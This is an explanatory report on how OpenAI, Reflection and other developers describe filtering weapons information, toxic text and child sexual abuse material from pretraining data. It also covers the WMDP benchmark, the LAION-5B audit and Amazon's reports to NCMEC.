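# What frontier AI developers have disclosed about filtering harmful material from pretraining data

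## What pretraining filtering is and what can be disclosed about it

Pretraining data filtering removes harmful material from text, code and images before a large language model learns from them. Developers target abusive language, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and technical information that would help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google have all said that they do some of this filtering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists shared filters against weapons-related content and CSAM among the research that experts consider most urgent. The companies have published little about their own filters, so it is harder to establish how much such filters achieve.

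### Where filtering sits in training

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from trillions of tokens of data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and makes a poor assistant. Post-training then turns it into a product through fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Developers do most of their work on refusals during post-training.

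Post-training changes a model's behaviour more easily than its knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that it is difficult to remove afterwards. A model may therefore refuse to explain how to grow a pathogen but still contain that information, which a clever prompt or further training can bring out. This is most worrying for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences for such models because no later user can reactivate a capability the model never learned. It also notes that a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone pastes into the prompt or that a search tool fetches.

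Developers also remove duplicates and badly written pages from a corpus, and they sometimes downsample a dataset, which means training on less of it. These practices are easy to confuse with filtering out harmful material, and a line in a model's documentation about filtering for quality and safety may refer to any combination of them.

### One document's way through the pipeline

A crawler collecting hundreds of millions of web pages for a corpus might copy one on which a university laboratory describes how it grows and stores a certain virus. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a combination of checks by web address, word list and classifier, and the page would go through them in roughly that order.

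A program first looks up the page's domain on a blocklist of sites known for pornography, abuse and the like. Casper and colleagues call this practice common but not standardised, so one developer's list may look little like another's. The university's domain is not on it, and the page goes through. (Images can undergo hash matching as well, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal pictures.)

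The next check takes little enough compute to run on every document. It can be a blocklist of words or a simple classifier that counts words and word pairs. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Any page that contained at least two of those terms was sent on for further review. About 91.6% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and stayed in the corpus without further review. The laboratory's page is full of virology terms, so it is sent on.

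Documents that the word list passes on go to a harmfulness classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to score how likely each document is to be unwanted, say from 0 to 1. The classifier takes account of meaning, so it may be able to tell a vaccine leaflet from a laboratory protocol. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 198,184 documents. Because it scored only what the word list had passed on, it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the language model. Filtering is done in stages because the most accurate classifier often requires too much computation to run over a whole corpus, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025).

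If the classifier gives the page a score of 0.8, the developer deletes it with a threshold of 0.7 but keeps it with a threshold of 0.9. The developer's choice of threshold reflects how much harmless text it is willing to lose to catch more harmful text.

### A worked example

To illustrate that trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a corpus holds a million documents, 4,000 of them harmful. A classifier with a 90% hit rate (the share of harmful documents it flags) and a 1% false-alarm rate (the share of harmless documents it flags) catches 3,600 harmful documents and misses 400. It also flags 9,960 of the 996,000 harmless ones. The developer deletes all 13,560 flagged documents, nearly three quarters of them harmless. This happens even with a decent classifier because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 249 to 1, so flagging 1% of the harmless documents leads to more deletions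 than flagging 90% of the harmful ones.

| Invented filter | Harmful removed | Harmful missed | Harmless removed | Share of corpus removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone (90% hits, 1% false alarms) | 3,600 | 400 | 9,960 | 1.4% |
| Same classifier, lower threshold (98% hits, 5% false alarms) | 3,920 | 80 | 49,800 | 5.4% |
| Word list first, then classifier | 3,420 | 580 | 3,984 | 0.7% |
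| Poor classifier (40% hits, 1.2% false alarms) | 1,600 | 2,400 | 11,952 | 1.4% |

Lowering the threshold catches another 320 harmful documents but also flags almost 40,000 more harmless ones. In the two-stage version, the word list sends the classifier 95% of the harmful documents and 8% of the harmless ones. The classifier then flags 90% of the harmful documents it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. The 5% is higher than before because the harmless documents that reach the classifier resemble the harmful ones. The classifier has to score 83,480 documents instead of a million, and the developer loses less harmless text, but the two stages together miss 580 harmful documents.

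A real corpus is far larger. The one used in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, has over 400 million documents, according to the accompanying blog post. At the rates in the table's top row, filtering a corpus of that size would leave 160,000 harmful documents.

A real developer also never knows the true number of harmful documents. It estimates hit rates on a labelled sample, which may not resemble the corpus. Web text comes in many languages, and whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. O'Brien and colleagues responded to this uncertainty by deliberately removing too much. Their stricter filter skipped the second stage and deleted every document the word list caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining corpus.

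### Removing knowledge and changing behaviour

Developers filter pretraining data for two different purposes. Removing weapons information is meant to keep the model from learning, for instance, how to handle a dangerous pathogen, while removing toxic text is meant to make the model behave better. Toxic text is rude, hateful or abusive language, which in practice means whatever a toxicity classifier scores highly. The same methods can serve both purposes, but success at one is poor evidence of success at the other.

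O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering can keep a model from learning scientific and engineering facts because these are precise and only a small part of the corpus teaches them. Abuse, they suggest, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick up what it needs from novels, court reports and forum arguments. Some exposure to harmful text may even be useful. In earlier experiments by other groups, models trained on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful text were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data, even though both had the same safety training. The experimenters guessed that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it.

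In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues similarly find that filtering is more effective on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Casper and colleagues agree, and add that filtering niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards either. Stephen Casper contributed to all three works, so these are not three independent judgements. The point about niche topics does suggest that breadth itself matters. If a filter removes one technique but leaves the surrounding field, a model may be able to reconstruct it from what remains.

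Filtering may not work for some kinds of knowledge. In computer security, for example, attackers and defenders rely on much the same facts. Anthropic has acknowledged that certain dual-use capabilities, those with both good and harmful uses, might be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

### WMDP and the chance-corrected score

Testing whether a filter has kept a model from learning hazardous information requires questions that don't reveal that information themselves. The usual test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes as 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cyberattack. Later users work with a somewhat smaller set; the approximate counts in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) add up to about 3,670. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge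 that leads to, is closely related to, or is a component of hazardous knowledge, and removed whatever they judged sensitive. One question asks which viral vector carries genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would need to know.

There is some evidence that the proxy works. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish. They tested two models on these questions, before and after a treatment meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, and each time the scores were close to those on the public questions. A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, because it may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

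Guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. The chance-corrected score therefore subtracts 25 percentage points from a model's accuracy. To express what a filter did, Chen and colleagues divide the filtered model's chance-corrected score by that of an unfiltered control, a model that they trained in the same way on data from which they had removed nothing:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

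A value of 1 means that the filter made no difference, and 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing. In their experiment, accuracy was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it, a drop of 2.9 points. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which gives a relative score of 0.67, or a 33% reduction. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the 33% may imagine a larger drop in accuracy. The ratio also becomes unstable when the control barely beats chance. For example, a fall from 27% to 26% would count as a 50% reduction.

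A model can score above the 25% expected from chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore discarded the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868, and also ran a version in which the model is never shown the options side by side.

### Six levels of disclosure

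Developers describe a released model in a document called a model card or system card, and that is where a statement about filtering usually appears. Such statements vary a great deal in what they give away. They can be ranked on six levels:

1. A filter exists.
2. Which categories of material it covers, such as CSAM or CBRN information.
3. How it works: the blocklists, the type of classifier, the threshold, the stages of training at which it applies.
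4. How much it removed, as a number or share of documents or tokens.
5. What effect it had on the model, harmful and harmless abilities alike, against an unfiltered control.
6. How that effect changes with model size.

A developer can skip a level, for instance by disclosing the amount removed but not the method. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues listed several frontier developers that had mentioned filtering and found that none gave precise details of what it had filtered, how, how much, or how it had evaluated the result. EleutherAI attributes private companies' silence to competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits over training data. Both motives would apply whether a filter was good or bad, so a developer's silence is weak evidence of its filter's quality.

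Statements at levels 1 and 2 commit a developer to a practice, but outsiders cannot use them to tell a thorough filter from a perfunctory one. Level 3 disclosures let other researchers look for gaps, such as a word list that exists only in English. Level 4 disclosures give the amount removed, which does not show how well a filter works. In the invented example, the good classifier and the poor one each remove 1.4% of the corpus, but the poor one misses six times as many harmful documents. The amount is still useful to know. Casper and colleagues observe that model cards often omit it, along with the computation spent on filtering, and that this makes it hard to work out why one filter succeeded where another failed.

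Only a level 5 disclosure shows whether the filter changed the model. Measuring that change requires a control model that matches the filtered one in everything except the filter, including the amount of training. A rival's model or the developer's previous one is not an adequate control, because it will also differ in size, data and post-training. To keep the amount of training equal, Chen and colleagues drew their filtered dataset from a larger pool, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some documents a second time. Such a comparison requires pretraining a model twice. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing one leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers have a strong reason to run these comparisons on smaller models.

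Level 6 would connect those smaller models to the largest ones. More capable models tend to learn more from each example, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether they therefore need more extensive filtering. In the invented example, a large model might learn a good deal from the 400 documents that slip through, even if a small model learns nothing from them. The gap between the filtered model and its unfiltered control could also widen with size, since a larger control would learn more from the 4,000 harmful documents that the filter mostly removes. Training such pairs at several sizes would show which happens. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs at a single size, 6.9 billion parameters, and left the trend across sizes to future work.

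## What model documentation says is removed

In 2024 OpenAI published a list of the harmful material it filters out of training data. It names less in the data sections of its later cards for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Reflection, a newer company that released the open-weight model Beam in 2026, names one broad category of harmful text and leaves finer detection for later. Neither company's description of these filters includes the amount of harmful material removed or the effect on the model, so the descriptions reach level 3 of the scale at most.

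### OpenAI's list of 2024

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, a tool it also offers to customers for flagging harmful content, to filter out training data that could contribute to "harmful content or information hazards". OpenAI names four kinds: child sexual abuse material (CSAM), hateful content, violence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) information. The training data ran up to October 2023 and came from web crawls, standard research datasets and the archives of commercial partners.

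That list mixes material that affects a model's behaviour with material that adds to its knowledge. OpenAI doesn't explain which tool filters which category, so a reader cannot tell whether weapons information had its own classifier or went through one built mainly to detect abuse.

OpenAI also removed sexual material from its image-generation data, reduced the personal information in the corpus, and deleted pictures whose owners had opted out of training. It digitally fingerprinted the opted-out pictures and says it removed every copy. It says only that its filters "help exclude" harmful text, which is reasonable because no classifier catches everything.

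The GPT-4o statement reaches level 2 and part of level 3. OpenAI names categories of material and types of filtering tool, but does not give a threshold, a list of languages or error rates.

OpenAI did publish error rates for another classifier in the same card. GPT-4o is allowed to speak only in a few preset voices, and this classifier ends the conversation if the voice drifts from them. In OpenAI's tests it caught every meaningful deviation, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 96% in English and 95% in other languages. The same two measures for the CBRN filter would let outsiders estimate how much weapons information stayed in the corpus and how much ordinary biology the filter removed.

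OpenAI also measured the effect of post-training. An early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice in 83% of test cases, and the released version did so in 98%. The two versions may differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment. OpenAI gives no similar before-and-after measurement for the pretraining filters described in the card.

### Shorter statements in later cards

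A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) had three sentences on filtering. The first describes "rigorous filtering" for data quality and to reduce risks, and the second concerns personal information. In the third, OpenAI again names the Moderation API and safety classifiers, now to filter "harmful or sensitive content". The only example is sexual content involving a minor. The passage no longer mentions hateful content, violence or CBRN, but OpenAI introduces its example with the word "including", so it may still have filtered all three.

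The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) now has only one sentence on filtering. In it, OpenAI says it put the data through its processing pipeline, partly to reduce personal information, but names no harmful category or tool. Taken alone, that sentence does not reach level 1 for harmful material.

OpenAI named CBRN in 2024 but not in the corresponding passages for GPT-5 or Astra. This does not show that it stopped filtering weapons information. In a summary of Astra's training content for the EU, dated the day before the card, OpenAI describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "filtered for quality and safety". Evidently, OpenAI did some safety filtering that the card's data section does not mention.

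OpenAI also appears to reuse the text of these sections from one release to the next, trimming it along the way. The GPT-5.6 card of July 2026 introduces its training data in almost the same words as the GPT-5 card, and the Astra card's paragraph on reasoning repeats GPT-5's nearly word for word. OpenAI could therefore drop a phrase without changing the pipeline. The reused wording is also poor evidence that the 2024 filters are still running, or that OpenAI has adapted them to newer data.

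The timing is still awkward, because OpenAI stopped mentioning weapons information in its description of the training data just as it was becoming more worried about what its models could do. In August 2025 it decided to treat GPT-5's main reasoning model as "High" in biological and chemical capability, a level it reserves for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same treatment to all three models in that family.

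OpenAI called its High rating for GPT-5 a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold, so the rating does not prove that a CBRN filter failed. There is also no public unfiltered control for GPT-5 that would show whether one did.

Test scores alone can't show whether a difference between releases came from changes to the pretraining data. On difficult test conversations, the faster GPT-5 model did better than GPT-4o at withholding illicit advice but worse on threatening hate speech, and both differences were statistically significant. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a new post-training method. The decline might have come from changes to the pretraining data, changes to post-training or something else.

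In the safety overview of the Astra card, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to improvements ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. Changing the composition of the data can mean adding helpful text as well as removing harmful text. Astra also differs from its predecessor in many other ways, so the lower rate is evidence only about the combined effect of the changes.

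### Reflection's Beam report

Reflection pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens. The model has 501.3 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. The forecasting site FutureSearch dates Beam's release to 16 October 2026 and ranks it tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several capability tests.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says in its introduction that the company filtered harmful content and personal information during pretraining. In the detailed passage, the only harmful content it mentions filtering is "not safe for work" content, a term it does not define but which usually means pornography and sometimes gore. Reflection also removed duplicates so that the model would memorise less, and removed or redacted personal data. The report adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual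 harms.

This level 2 statement covers one loosely defined category and describes the method only as "automated". Reflection names no filter for weapons information, and its plan for tailored detection suggests that Beam did not have one, which is a significant gap for an open-weight model.

The report gives exact removal figures, but they are for quality filters. Reflection started with 111.0 trillion tokens of English web text. Removing near-duplicates left 52.7 trillion, simple rules about length and formatting cut that to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers cut it to 9.7 trillion. Together, these steps removed about 91% of the tokens. They probably removed some pornography and abuse too, since a lot of it is on badly written or repetitive pages.

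Reflection tested its quality classifier on hard cases that included well-written documents on taboo subjects, which suggests that it wanted to judge quality separately from topic. A well-written weapons protocol might therefore have passed easily. Reflection also built separate pipelines to keep technical web pages. It calculated that the usual web filters would have deleted 80–88% of the tokens in its final collections of pages on mathematics, code and science. Science and other technical subjects made up 24% of the training mixture, and the model was trained on that material about twice on average. A future filter for hazardous biology would have to remove some of this material, and any loss of useful ability would probably start there.

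Reflection also shows that a developer can measure how well a filter detects rare material. It converted PDF files to text with a model that sometimes gets stuck repeating text. These failures are so rare that a random sample would contain too few to test a detector, so Reflection oversampled suspicious pages and weighted the results to represent the full corpus. The detector caught 92.0% of repetitive pages and wrongly flagged 0.06% of clean ones. Of the pages it flagged, 89.5% were repetitive.

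Those figures imply that roughly 0.5% of pages were repetitive, close to the 0.4% of documents that were harmful in the invented example earlier. Most of the documents deleted in that example were harmless, a problem Reflection's detector avoids because its false-alarm rate is much lower. A harmfulness classifier may never be as accurate, because harm is harder to define than repetition, but the same sampling method could measure its accuracy. Reflection gives no error rates for its filter on explicit content.

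Reflection had the means to go further, to levels 5 and 6. Before changing its pretraining recipe, it tests the change on a "ladder" of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, and looks for a consistent trend. When it tested quality thresholds this way, the smallest models did best on only the top three of twenty quality tiers, and the largest did best on the top six. Reflection expected this trend to continue at larger sizes, so it kept nine tiers for Beam.

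Harmful text may not follow the same pattern. The result does show why a filter tuned on a small model may be wrong for a large one, and that a developer can publish such a trend without releasing its corpus. The ladder mainly measures how well a model predicts ordinary web pages and code. It would be good at detecting whether safety filtering reduces general capability, but detecting a safety benefit would require separate tests of hazardous knowledge or harmful behaviour.

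Beam's published safety results cover the finished model. In Reflection's own conversational tests, Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Reflection also rates Beam's effect on biological and chemical weapons risk as "Limited", meaning that it does not materially increase the danger relative to comparable open-weight models. An unfiltered model could receive that rating if those comparable models already had the same knowledge.

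Reflection isolates the effect of model size in post-training. It trained the model used to teach Beam its safety behaviour at 100 billion and at 501 billion parameters, with the same data and recipe. The larger version refused 48.7% fewer harmless requests, in relative terms, and did 3.1% worse on harmful ones. Pretraining runs with and without the content filter would isolate the filter's effect in the same way, at whatever model size the company could afford.

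### Which harms depend on context

The GPT-4o card explains why OpenAI puts most of its effort into measures other than filtering. OpenAI finds that most of the effective testing and mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering alone cannot deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms". It cites no experiment for this finding, and whether the claim is right depends on the kind of harm.

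The argument is sound for many of the harms in OpenAI's cards. GPT-4o should name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger's voice recites the opening of the Gettysburg Address, but it should not identify a celebrity by voice from a random sentence. Deleting documents could not teach the model that distinction. The Astra card covers conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the danger, and it sets stricter limits for users under 18. An answer about dieting may be fine for one person and harmful to another, so the model has to judge the situation, which requires knowledge of the subject.

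Hateful and violent text mostly belongs here too. The same slur can appear in a threat, a court judgment or a victim's account, and a classifier that reads the whole document can tell some of these uses apart. Filtering may make abusive output less likely by default, but it cannot determine when repeating an offensive phrase is appropriate.

The importance of context varies more for explicit material. A developer of an image generator may decide that its model doesn't need any sexual pictures, and then the context of each picture hardly matters. A text model has to answer questions about sex, health and literature, so removing all explicit material would limit it more. CSAM is the clearest exception to OpenAI's argument, since developers have no legitimate reason to train on such images in any context.

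The argument is weakest for CBRN. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about a pathogen in the same words, so whether the request is dangerous often depends on who is asking. But the answer requires the same knowledge whoever asks. A model that never learned a critical step cannot reveal it to either of them, however well the attacker disguises his purpose.

OpenAI's later approach to such questions fits this view better than its 2024 statement does. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes training the model to answer dual-use questions at a high level while withholding details that would make an answer actionable. A pretraining filter could make the same distinction between general understanding and specific instructions by removing detailed protocols and keeping textbooks. Chen and colleagues measured a partial reduction in hazardous knowledge, which gives some reason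 to think this can work.

The main argument against filtering is that it takes knowledge away from everyone, including legitimate users such as the biologists OpenAI would like to serve. OpenAI runs its models on its own servers, so it can treat users differently. It trained Astra to have an adjustable refusal boundary, which becomes more conservative for users flagged as potentially high-risk. A company with a closed model therefore has a sensible reason to rely on post-training and monitoring, even for CBRN.

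The reason does not apply to Beam, because once Reflection has published the weights, it cannot adjust a boundary for a suspicious user or cut off his access. For CBRN, OpenAI's argument therefore shows only that filtering is not sufficient and that a developer that controls access has other tools. It is not evidence that a CBRN filter is ineffective, and OpenAI itself listed CBRN among the things it filtered.

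### The statements side by side

The table covers the information each document contains about training data. "Not stated" means the document does not describe filtering of harmful material. Reflection's figures for quality filters do not count as such a description.

| Developer | Document | Date | Categories named | Method named | Amount removed | Effect reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
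| OpenAI | GPT-4o card | August 2024 | CSAM, hateful content, violence, CBRN; explicit images | Moderation API, safety classifiers | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 card | August 2025 | "Harmful or sensitive content", with sexual content involving a minor as the example | Moderation API, safety classifiers | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra card | September 2026 | None beyond personal information | "Data processing pipeline" | Not stated | Not stated |
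| OpenAI | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "Safety", for text | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reflection | Beam report | 2026 | "Not safe for work" content | Automated filtering | Not stated | Not stated |

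## Child sexual abuse material: removal, reports to authorities and dataset audits

Sexual material involving children is the only harmful category named in both OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 cards. Developers are also less free to study this category than any other, because they would have to train an unfiltered control model on abuse images they had found and deliberately kept. Possessing such images is a federal crime in the United States, and most American institutions may not look at them to verify a find, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023). No developer can therefore lawfully produce a level 5 disclosure about its filter for these images.

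Outsiders must rely on three other kinds of evidence: voluntary commitments, audits of public datasets, and reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC is a US nonprofit that receives tips through its CyberTipline and makes them available to the police. American online companies must report CSAM once they become aware of it, but the law does not require them to look for it, as Yiota Souras of NCMEC testified to a House committee. A company that searches carefully will have more to report than one that never searches, so a high number of reports is not in itself a sign of carelessness.

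### How developers look for it

Developers start with hash matching. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 is a short code computed from a file. It changes completely if a single byte changes, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA changes only a little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. The program compares this hash with those of known abuse images and declares a match if the distance between two hashes is small enough. Raising the distance limit catches more altered copies but also more innocent pictures that look similar. Neither kind can find an image that no child-protection organisation has listed yet.

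A developer needs a classifier to detect new images, and it has to determine both whether a picture is sexual and whether the person in it is a child. The second is often impossible to determine from the picture alone. Kathryn Seigfried-Spellar, a forensics researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that she will not collect images from adult forums on Reddit because she cannot verify the ages of the people who post there. The classifier is also hard to build because few organisations are allowed to hold the images needed to train it.

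Developers can also drop every page from websites known to host abuse material, but this works badly for material on ordinary sites. In *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the Stanford Internet Observatory traced known abuse images in one dataset to mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. A developer using this method would have to exclude all of those sites to remove the images.

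The last step is to filter legal images. An image generator trained on both adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children may combine the two and produce abuse images, even if its training data contained none. To prevent this, a developer can remove one of the two kinds of image. OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data for its generator DALL-E 2, and later did the same for GPT-4o. The classifier will miss some images, and users of an open-weight generator can undo the filtering by training it further. Because both kinds of image are legal, a developer could train a control model without this filter and measure the filter's effect.

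Hash matching is much less effective on text, because anyone who retells a story changes most of its words. Text filters have to rely on word lists and classifiers, which must distinguish a sexual story about a child from a court judgment or a survivor's account. The federal possession law covers visual material, so there is also less of a legal obstacle to training an unfiltered control model if it is trained only on text. OpenAI has not published a comparison with an unfiltered control for the text filters described in its cards.

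### The audit of LAION-5B

The best public evidence of how much child sexual abuse material gets past filters comes from LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion web links to captioned images. LAION, a nonprofit that builds open datasets for research, released it with funding from Stability AI, and parts of it were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION had filtered the links for illegal content before release, but one of its engineers wrote in a public chat in 2021 that there was "no guarantee" that the filters had caught everything.

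David Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, tested those filters for the Stanford Internet Observatory. He began by sending PhotoDNA the links that LAION's classifier had marked as "not safe for work". The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may lawfully view such images, checked the matches. Thiel then looked for new candidates with a nearest-neighbour search, which represents each image as a list of numbers and finds images whose numbers are close to those of the confirmed ones. He also used cryptographic hashes and machine-learning classifiers. His team never viewed the abuse images.

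The team examined more than 32 million entries, about half a percent of the dataset, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them. Thiel called the result a significant undercount, because hash lists are incomplete, many links had stopped working since LAION collected them, and classifiers for unsafe images make mistakes.

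LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023. Releasing a cleaned version was risky because anyone could have compared it with the original and used the missing links to find abuse images. Thiel told 404 Media that he had come to think the LAION datasets should be scrapped. His group also asked people who had built training sets on LAION-5B to delete them or have them cleaned. Fortune (2023) reports that the group wanted an older version of Stable Diffusion withdrawn as well.

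LAION cleaned the list and republished it. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes matching the dataset against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a similar British organisation, and against hashes from Thiel. LAION removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. It also deleted about 65 million other entries that both its classifier and a keyword filter flagged as suspicious, and a stricter edition leaves out about 176 million. These larger deletions hide the 2,236 links among millions of others, so other people can clean their own copies by comparing the lists.

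LAION's figures also show how much depends on the choice of hash list. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes produced 18 matches, the Canadian centre's 14 million produced 1,129, and Thiel's 3,114 produced 1,714. Many of these overlap. Even so, at least 1,089 of the 2,236 links matched only Thiel's hashes, so a developer that had used both organisations' lists and looked for exact copies would have missed almost half. (Some of Thiel's candidates may have been innocent, since LAION did not open the links.)

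LAION describes 2,236 links as an upper bound and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. But it is an upper bound only for material that LAION's partners already knew about. It excludes images that were not on any list and altered copies that an exact hash would miss. LAION's argument that many of the links are probably dead is stronger, because its partners work to get known images taken down.

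The audit found the images in LAION-5B but did not establish how they affected Stable Diffusion. Thiel wrote that their presence does not necessarily affect the output drastically, because a model can already combine the concepts of sexual activity and children, but that it "likely does still exert influence". He also considered repeated copies of the same picture a problem, particularly because they reinforce images of specific victims. Stability AI replied that it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B.

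### The Safety by Design commitments

In April 2024, four months after the audit, Thorn and All Tech Is Human published Safety by Design principles for generative AI. Both are nonprofits; Thorn makes tools for detecting CSAM, and All Tech Is Human works on responsible technology. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They agreed to source training data responsibly, to remove and report any CSAM in it, and to address the risk of training image, video and audio generators on data that contains both depictions of children and adult sexual content. The principles also cover the release and later maintenance of models.

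Amazon has published annual accounts of its progress on these voluntary commitments. In its 2024 transparency report, Amazon says that it scans the datasets used to build its models for known CSAM, then removes and reports what it finds. It repeats this in the 2025 report and adds numbers. Both reports describe scanning only for "known" material, which means images already on a list. Amazon does not describe using a classifier to find new abuse images in its training data, or separating depictions of children from adult content.

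Demand for this kind of cleaning seems to have grown. David Rust-Smith, a data scientist at Thorn, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that many more people had come to Thorn for help with datasets over the past year, including "some of the biggest players", whom he would not name.

### Amazon's million reports

Amazon's scanning first attracted attention through a misunderstanding. In July 2025, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet, the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, attributes the misunderstanding to the CyberTipline form, on which companies tick the same "Generative AI" box for pictures made by AI, users' attempts to make them, and old images found in training data.

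*Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg article carried by The Star, explains what Amazon had meant by the tick. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images. An automatic tool had compared training data with hashes of known CSAM involving real victims, and about 99.97% of the reports came from scanning data that was not Amazon's own. Amazon also said it deliberately used an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced many false positives. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

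In April 2026, Amazon (2026) answered a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amazon said it had detected 1,098,047 possible instances of child sexual abuse material in 2025, removed them all before training and reported them. People then reviewed the reports and confirmed 4,376. Amazon retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%.

Only one in 250 of Amazon's detections was CSAM, which suggests that its tool used perceptual hashing with a very loose matching threshold, since exact hashes almost never match by accident. Amazon says in its 2025 transparency report that it scanned billions of pieces of content. If that means at least two billion, the tool wrongly flagged under 0.06% of them, and the CSAM that Amazon confirmed came to roughly two items per million at most. Reflection's detector for repetitive pages had about the same false-positive rate,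 but most of its detections were correct because repetitive pages were far more common than CSAM.

A loose matching threshold is defensible if flagged images are only deleted, because a developer loses very little by removing a million harmless images from a collection of billions. It is harder to defend if the same million images are reported to NCMEC as suspected crimes. Amazon already knew how to avoid such false reports, since human reviewers verify hash matches for its photo storage service.

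NCMEC also complained about missing information, which would have been a problem even if every report had been correct. It found that the police could act on none of the 1.1 million reports because Amazon had supplied no location or suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, had already told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the images came from or whether they were still online. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file nor its hash.

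Amazon said it did not have the information because of how it sourced the data. It told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC about this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024. An Amazon representative gave NCMEC a somewhat different explanation, saying that the company had intentionally designed its systems not to collect or retain information about the content or the associated user. By April 2026, however, Amazon could send web addresses for confirmed images "where available", so at least some of the sources were recoverable.

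People at Amazon now confirm each detection from the public web before reporting it, and the reports include the file, its name and its source address, according to an August 2026 update from NCMEC summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*.

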